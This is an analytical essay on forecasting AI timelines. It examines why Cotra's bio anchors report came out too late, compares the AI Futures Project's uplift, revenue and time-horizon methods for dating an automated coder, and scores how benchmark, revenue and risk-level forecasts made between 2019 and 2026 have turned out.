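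The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts all the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode and about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. The genome anchor assumes a model with the brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

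The other three anchors assume an ordinary neural network with the brain's processing power. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The amount is between a second and a quarter of an hour for the short anchor, up to about 12 days for the medium one, and up to about 32 years for the long one. Cotra considered this amount the largest uncertainty in the report.

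She gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

For the second half, Cotra projected three trends. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

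Combining the halves gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Which input did the damage

By 2026 that median looked much too late to most people who follow the subject. The blogger Scott Alexander explained why in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she did not account for training runs getting longer, and she put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%.

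If algorithmic efficiency grows 30% a year, algorithms are 1.3⁵ = 3.7 times as efficient after five years. If it grows 200% a year, efficiency triples annually and algorithms are 3⁵ = 243 times as efficient. A forecast that assumes 30% when the true rate is 200% therefore underestimates effective compute by a factor of 65, even without any other error.

According to Alexander, the older models predicted total growth of 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data. On a logarithmic scale, the error about algorithms accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap. Most of the rest comes from physical compute, including longer training runs.

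A simplified version of the model shows how much the arrival date depends on the growth rate. In the table, effective compute starts at the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and grows at a constant rate until it reaches each anchor's median.

| Anchor | FLOP needed | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
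| Short | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates are earlier than Cotra's own because she projected slower growth after 2025. Correcting the growth rate brings the medium anchor forward by almost ten years. At the old growth rate, she would have had to cut the threshold nearly 200,000-fold to get the same change.

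Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning over hours to days, barely changes the model's estimate, because the extreme anchors, including the nematode one that critics mocked, cancel out. This doesn't vindicate averaging, since two bad guesses on opposite sides of the truth can cancel by luck, and Alexander allows that this may have happened. The table also allows a small test of the lifetime anchor. At the faster rate, effective compute passed that anchor around 2025 and no transformative AI appeared, so the anchor was too low.

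In Cotra's defence, she had very little research on algorithmic progress to use. She relied mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of only one other attempt to measure such progress, from 2013, and did not examine it closely because it mostly predated deep learning. Researchers later found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where the simple improvements are already used up, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

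The defence accounts for most of the error but not all of it. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that to about 30% because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI, and because a transformative model might need progress on several separate problems. Had she used the study's figure unchanged, five years would have brought a 13-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one, which is still far below 243-fold.

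She acknowledged in the report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and she invited readers to change the number. But as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out two years later, the model used a single value for it rather than a range. If the model had given some weight to both 30% and 200% growth, it would have produced a much wider spread of dates. Instead, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median. The commentator nostalgebraist had also noticed that the seemingly complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and had identified this one almost in passing.

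Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030. Alexander takes this as good news for forecasting, since correcting one or two inputs turns a poor forecast into a prescient one. That seems generous, because the corrected date only agrees with what many forecasters now believe. No AI has yet met the definition, so nobody knows whether the thresholds were any good.

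Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a different objection, which doesn't depend on any of the inputs. If scaling up current methods would work only in the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find a better method before then. The arrival date is the earliest date among all the routes that could work:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …)

A model of one route therefore predicts arrival too late on average, which is also why Karnofsky read its date as a rough upper bound. Progress on the existing route was later fast enough to shorten timelines without a new route.

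### Three ways to place the automated coder

Newer forecasting models keep effective compute as the path but use recent data to place the threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project did this for the automated coder in August 2026. The project treats the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. The best AI model then scored 161, and the top score was rising by 15 points a year. The project estimates in three ways how many more points an automated coder needs.

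The oldest method uses time horizons. The forecaster picks the horizon that an automated coder would need and estimates when models will reach it. But nobody knows what horizon that is, and the AI Futures Project concedes that there may be no finite horizon that is enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially.

Judgement therefore plays a large part in the arrival date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which is one reason its dates moved earlier. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the arrival date about six months earlier.

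The choice of tasks can matter more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap to check at around 20 times METR's figure, though its author had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it puts the horizon at a half or a third of METR's. Naam found a far larger gap, a factor of 33 for OpenAI. If the horizon doubles every four months, dividing it by two or three delays the arrival by four to six months, and dividing it by 33 delays the arrival by 20 months.

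The revenue method assumes that the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer grows exponentially with the ECI. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, or about a year's progress. If an automated coder would bring in ten times today's revenue, revenue would reach that level in about a year at the historical rate. The August update forecasts that growth will slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, and at sixfold growth it would take about 15 months. Revenue can also rise because a company uses more of its computing power to serve customers, which doesn't bring an automated coder any closer.

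The project gives most weight to the last method, coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the project tracks uplift minus one, the extra speed, and assumes that it grows exponentially. If uplift is U today, the extra speed doubles every D months and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U*, then the wait in months is

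T = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
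|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.6 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

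In this method, the arrival date depends least on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 10 to 32 delays the date by nine months, and this low sensitivity is the method's main attraction. The full model's median for the threshold is 32, but Kokotajlo uses 20 because a company can use AI for a coding task even when AI does it less efficiently than a person.

Today's uplift is uncertain. The figure of 1.04 is the bottom of a range from a METR study. METR thinks the range is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The figure of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April 2026 survey. Todd is sceptical of it because the survey was informal and over-represented the heaviest users, and cites an estimate of about 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

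The doubling time comes from the same sort of survey. In September 2025, the median answer among about 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent within the company was a speedup of 1.25 times. Seven months later, the average was 4 times. The extra speed had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it to five months to give weight to colleagues who think progress has felt slower.

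They argue that exaggeration by the staff would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. That is right if people overstate their extra speed by the same factor every time. But the starting figure is so small that a modest error in it matters. If the true answer in September was 1.5, the extra speed grew only sixfold, and the unadjusted doubling time is 2.7 months instead of two. The two surveys also asked different groups and averaged the answers differently. I would not trust the five-month estimate to be within a factor of two of the true value, and the table shows that an error of that size shifts the arrival date by almost two years.

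The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, and an error in it would affect all three. The same people also chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift result before he set his uplift inputs. They also say some unconscious bias is possible.

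Nor did a shared model lead its authors to a shared forecast. In August, assuming that nobody slows AI down on purpose, they gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

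Part of the spread comes from different inputs and part from adjustments each author made afterwards. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. Their dates at the 90% level are four decades apart, and nearly all of that gap comes from how much each trusts the model.

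### Agreeing on the benchmarks and not on the date

Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about what benchmark scores imply. Erdil considers benchmarks a poor guide to whether AI can replace people, so raising the threshold doesn't fully capture his view.

A forecaster can express that doubt by adding a second path. Suppose that automating research takes skill at well-specified coding and also skill at open-ended work, such as deciding which question is worth a year of effort. The milestone then arrives only when both are ready:

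T = max(T_coding, T_open-ended)

If coding reaches its threshold in 2028 and open-ended work in 2045, the arrival date is 2045, and even a perfect forecast of coding scores would not predict it. Leaving out a requirement makes a single-path model's date too early, while leaving out alternative routes, as Yudkowsky points out, makes it too late. Most arguments about endpoint models are about which of these omissions is larger.

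Epoch AI uses RE-Bench as an example of what a benchmark can leave out. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning problems meant to track the automation of AI research. Each problem gives quick, clear feedback, and a model seldom has to work on several at once. A research team at an AI company works with millions of lines of code and runs many experiments at the same time. A model could do very well on the seven problems and still be unable to run the team's project.

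Short-run accuracy has not shown whose arrival dates are better. In a survey of 421 forecasters about AI in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One would expect this result if the groups disagree mainly about the threshold for HLMI, since a year of benchmark scores tests only their forecasts of the path.

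Forecasters can be asked about the link directly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about hypothetical test results. One question was how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Two people who answer 10% and 80% disagree about whether such results would lead to that acceleration, which is a separate question from when AI will pass the tests.

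A forecaster can also reduce the dispute by choosing a measure closer to the milestone. People argue less about what a twentyfold coding uplift would mean than about what a one-year time horizon would mean. But a test suite can measure a time horizon to within a factor of a few, while estimates of uplift still depend largely on asking engineers how much faster they feel they work with AI. The AI Futures Project has in effect accepted a worse measurement in exchange for a clearer threshold, which leads to the range of dates in the uplift table.

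### Feedback from AI to AI research

So far we have assumed that AI's progress does not affect its growth rate. If AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate depends on how far AI has already come, so dividing the remaining distance by the current speed no longer gives the time to arrival.

Suppose the milestone is 24 months away at the old pace, and AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If the pace stays there, the wait is 24/1.7, or about 14 months. If the pace instead doubles after every 12 months' worth of progress at the old pace, the first half takes about seven months and the second about three and a half, so the wait falls to under 11 months.

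Feedback also makes the choice of threshold matter less. If the milestone is 48 months away at the old pace, the wait at a steady 1.7 times that pace is 28 months, twice as long as before. With feedback, it is about 13 months, less than three months longer than for the nearer threshold. The threshold is therefore decisive only for people who don't believe in strong feedback, and they and those who do will tend to misunderstand each other when they argue about it.

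The effect is large in published models too. When Davidson added a feedback term to Cotra's model in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

Feedback is weaker when faster programmers still have to wait for experiments. New algorithms help only after a developer has trained a model with them. The AI Futures Project did not account for this retraining time until August 2026, and including it made very fast growth less likely.

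METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, with AI perhaps responsible for 80% of the change, tested the project's feedback assumptions. In November, Lifland and colleagues interpreted the estimate as meaning that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) The probability of such a speedup in their August model had been less than 4%, even with the most aggressive author's inputs.

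They then kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these simulations was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of models' research taste (their skill at choosing experiments), with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. That acceleration explains only part of the difference, because the simulations they kept also tended to start with better research taste. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

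Filtering is a reasonable response to a surprising observation, but it works badly when the surprise is this large. Fewer than one simulation in 25 had an acceleration as large as the one observed, so the February 2027 date comes from unusual combinations of inputs. If the problem is the model's structure rather than its inputs, filtering won't fix it. An investigation into the cause reached no firm conclusion. The observation also depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

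Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that outperforms experts at almost everything. The AI Futures model treats this step as more AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People with long timelines usually dispute that assumption because they expect AI to need data from fields outside AI research, which a company can't produce by thinking harder. METR's report contains no evidence on this either way, so it gives readers who already doubted the step no reason to stop doubting it.

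Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, less of the acceleration comes from feedback, because a company has to buy more computers for each further gain of this kind.

### When organisations set the pace

The last step, from what AI can do to what it changes, involves people outside AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they argue that its effects will arrive as fast as people and organisations change.

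Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, because of regulation and because untested drugs can hurt people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that discovery takes three years and trials take seven. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3. Even instant discovery would save only another few months. If regulators could also shorten the trials to four years, the total would fall to 4.3. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat a bottleneck as the place to start work, and ask, for example, what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation. They criticise people who cite slow trials as if that settled the argument.

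Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They wrote that adoption lags decades behind invention in areas where mistakes endanger people.

People who expect superintelligence reply that it would overcome such obstacles. It might find legal and technical ways around many of them, including ways nobody has thought of. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years unless doctors accept a different kind of evidence, and persuading them depends on trust as much as intelligence. Revenue is better evidence against slow diffusion. The leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, so some customers are adopting AI very fast. However, they are mostly buying it for office work and programming, where mistakes are rarely fatal.

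How much diffusion delays an endpoint forecast depends on the milestone. It should add years, perhaps decades, to a date for tenfold economic growth. Cotra defined her milestone by its effect on the world, but her model stops when someone can afford to train the system, so it includes no time for hospitals, courts or factories to change. The automated coder milestone barely depends on diffusion, because the organisation that builds the coder is also the one that has to adopt it.

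For the same reason, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent AI from speeding up AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that prospect seriously but have doubts about AI's capability. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does work that is easy to check and how well it does open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If that gap persists, AI companies could automate most of their coding on the AI Futures Project's schedule and still need people to decide what the code is for.

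## Scoring path forecasts: the record so far

Nobody can score most AGI forecasts yet, because no AI has met their definitions of AGI. Path forecasts have target dates every year, and by late 2026 enough of those dates had passed to compare the forecasts with events.

### Error, coverage and pace

The error at a date is the gap between the forecast and the result. If someone forecasts a benchmark score of 62% and the best model gets 82%, the error is 20 percentage points. For quantities that grow by multiplying, such as revenue, a ratio is more informative. A forecast of $10 billion against a result of $20 billion is too low by a factor of two. Judging an error also requires a baseline. If a straight line through last year's scores would have missed by 5 points, a forecaster who missed by 8 did not improve on it.

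Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the result. If someone gives ten 80% intervals, about eight should contain the result. But anyone can get nearly full coverage by making the intervals very wide, so statisticians also score the width. For an 80% interval, the standard interval score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside, and lower is better. If the result is 82, an interval from 50 to 70 scores 20 + 10 × 12 = 140, while an interval from 30 to 90 scores 60. If the result is 65, the narrow interval scores 20 and the wide one still scores 60.

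Yes-or-no questions need a different measure. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 60% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.16. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The pace of progress is the speed of real progress divided by the speed a forecast described. Suppose a scenario has the time horizon double every three months, rising from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year. If the real horizon is 8 hours after a year, it took twelve months to reach a level the scenario reached in nine, so the pace is 9/12, or 0.75. Comparing the hours gained would give 7/15, or 0.47, but that figure depends more on the choice of a linear scale than on the forecast's accuracy.

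Pace puts test scores, revenue and chips into one unit, so a grader can average them. It also converts easily into dates. If the pace stays at 0.75, a milestone 21 months into the scenario will take 21/0.75 = 28 months. Its weakness is that an error in the scenario's starting point can look like slow progress. If the real horizon had started at half an hour, it would have doubled four times in the year, as fast as the scenario described, but the pace would still be 0.75.

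### The contests of 2019 to 2022

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) analyses forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Forecasts that were too optimistic were often far off, with the result falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

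Forecasters in a better-known contest made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought that forecast was bold, but a Google model scored 50.3% within the first year.

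The forecasters predicted roughly the right level but expected it three years too late, so progress was about four times as fast as they forecast. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt writes that the first year's results fell far into the right tail of the forecast distributions. Eli Lifland's forecast was further off than the crowd's. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted". Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the next section covers, did no better.

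Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" told a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI but, as he put it when introducing AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, "chickened out". Many readers now consider the story impressively accurate, but it was mostly narrative, so nobody can calculate an error or a coverage rate for it. It also expected AI propaganda to be powerful by now, but the newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author acknowledging that such propaganda has been less effective than feared.

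### Benchmark scores in 2025

The largest set of path forecasts for a single year comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered its survey about where AI would stand at the end of the year. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and they did not represent any wider group. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, most of them no more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

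Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
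| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores aren't percentages. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a human expert.

These are good forecasts for a year in which some scores more than doubled. The worst forecast was for Cybench, where some respondents did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because regulators might take an interest.

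The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The two errors cancelled when AI Digest combined the answers. Fifteen forecasters answered the same question on Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their median was 65.7%, and even their lower quartile, 52%, was well above the result.

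The results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the median forecaster's error from 6 points to almost 13.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. In Epoch AI's figures, pooled here across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%. On Cybench alone, 70% did. However, everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result, so the 81% is based on only five outcomes, even though there were nearly 700 intervals.

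People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups' average scores were almost equal. The earlier group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

### How a less enthusiastic panel did

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions to its LEAP panel concern later years, but events have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts.

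Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the panel's forecasts with the results so far. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, but the best model scored 53% a year earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030.

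The panel thus made lower forecasts for FrontierMath than the AI Digest respondents had made more than half a year earlier, even though it had plenty of information and was forecasting for a date a year later than theirs. Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were low. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought in percentage points, so he didn't see that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

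The panel also seems to have been too cautious about mathematical research. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems each with a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. A valid solution would not make the 60% forecast wrong, but few people who gave that forecast can have expected a solution within a year.

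### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, with a median and 20th and 80th percentiles for most quantities. Her forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon was out of date within weeks. By early March, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

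She did not take that estimate literally, and she also based her revision on other evidence. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She also argued in Planned Obsolescence that long tasks may be easier than their length suggests. People can usually divide a month-long project into smaller jobs, but they can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably and hand work to one another, they may manage much larger projects without becoming more capable.

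Her forecast for general capability has held up much better. She expected the top ECI score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, and in mid-August Lifland and colleagues put it at 161. If both figures use the same version of the index, the score had risen 7 of the expected 15 points with about three fifths of the period gone, slightly slower than she expected. Progress was therefore far ahead of her time-horizon forecast but slightly behind her ECI forecast, so an official who read only one of these results could not tell that the other pointed in the opposite direction.

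### Compute

Compute forecasts have a good record where outsiders can check them. Cotra's 2020 report came close on spending and hardware prices but failed on algorithmic progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own April 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, and judged that most of its compute figures for 2025 were on pace.

The possible exception was the largest single training run. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little. Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP makes their guess more plausible. A compute forecast can be rated "on pace" for years against a record that consists largely of outsiders' estimates, some of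 which use the same assumptions as the forecast.

Other forecasts about compute have got the timing wrong. In 2023 the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The editors marked this as a miss in 2024, but it came true later.

### Risk levels

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The company's 2023 safety framework had four levels (low, medium, high and critical) for each of four kinds of risk.

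| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved questions have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. These results give no evidence that the forecasters had skill, but three questions are far too few to show that they lacked it.

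The biological question accounted for most of the forecasting error, and the wording of its threshold helps explain why. A model reached the high level if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it could give meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training who wanted to create a known one. Many respondents argued that models would not invent novel threats. They were probably right, but meeting the second condition was enough to reach the high level. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help a novice.

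The detailed scenario in *AI 2027* did better on this point. It described a late-2025 model that could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. Lifland and Kokotajlo count that as on track because both OpenAI and Anthropic raised their biological risk levels in 2025. But forecasting these risk levels partly means forecasting a company's decisions. For example, the question on persuasion has no answer because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so even a forecaster who understood AI's persuasive power well could not have earned credit.

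### Revenue, use and public concern

The AI Digest respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, the worst coverage of any question in the survey.

On a logarithmic scale, the survey's outdated starting figure explains 48% of this miss, and the respondents' low growth forecast explains the other 52%. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Respondents forecast 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, while revenue grew 4.8-fold from the true one. Someone who started from the true figure and assumed threefold growth, the top of the common range, would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

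Later revenue forecasts have mostly been too low as well, though some are not due until the end of December.

| Forecast | Revenue and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median | Three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Largest company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Largest company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
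| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Cotra | Three companies, December 2026 | $110 billion | Not yet due |
| Todd | Leading companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet due |

Todd suspects his forecast will prove too high. Cotra's 80th percentile was $300 billion, so the outcome would probably still fall within her interval even if growth were very fast in the second half of the year.

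Wider measures of use changed more slowly, and forecasts of them were closer to the results. Most LEAP panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. AI Digest asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been around 0.4% in 2024, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%. The measure is so coarse that it hardly tests the forecasts, since the whole year's change amounts to two respondents in a poll of a thousand. *AI 2027* also overestimated this share, which was its largest error. In August 2026 its team wrote that AI seemed far more prominent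 than a year earlier even though the poll had barely moved, and wondered whether they should have picked a different question.

### How fast the world is moving through *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusual because it attached numbers to a full scenario and its authors then measured how fast the world was moving through it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario puts full automation of coding at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, coding automation would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay both by another half year or more.

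The 65% figure depends heavily on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. The mean pace of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%, but averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, because compute then counts as only one category. For example, if seven compute predictions had a pace of 100% and eight others had a pace of 50%, the plain average would be 73%. If the eight others fell into four categories, the average of the five categories would be 60%. They prefer to average by category because most of their uncertainty is about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of compute, so they care less about compute itself.

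The measured pace for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the forecast, because the authors published a graph that contained an error. The 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model they meant to use. Readers in 2025 saw only the graph's faster curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast, while 1.04 is a better guide to how accurate the intended model was.

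SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain, and was still below 85% at the end of the year.

AI's contribution to research speed, or uplift, was also far behind. The critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate, and argued that the 65% mainly reflected test scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. This is a serious criticism, since the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. But part of the shortfall arose because the authors had since lowered their estimate of what uplift was in early 2025, so the real path started at a lower level than the scenario's.

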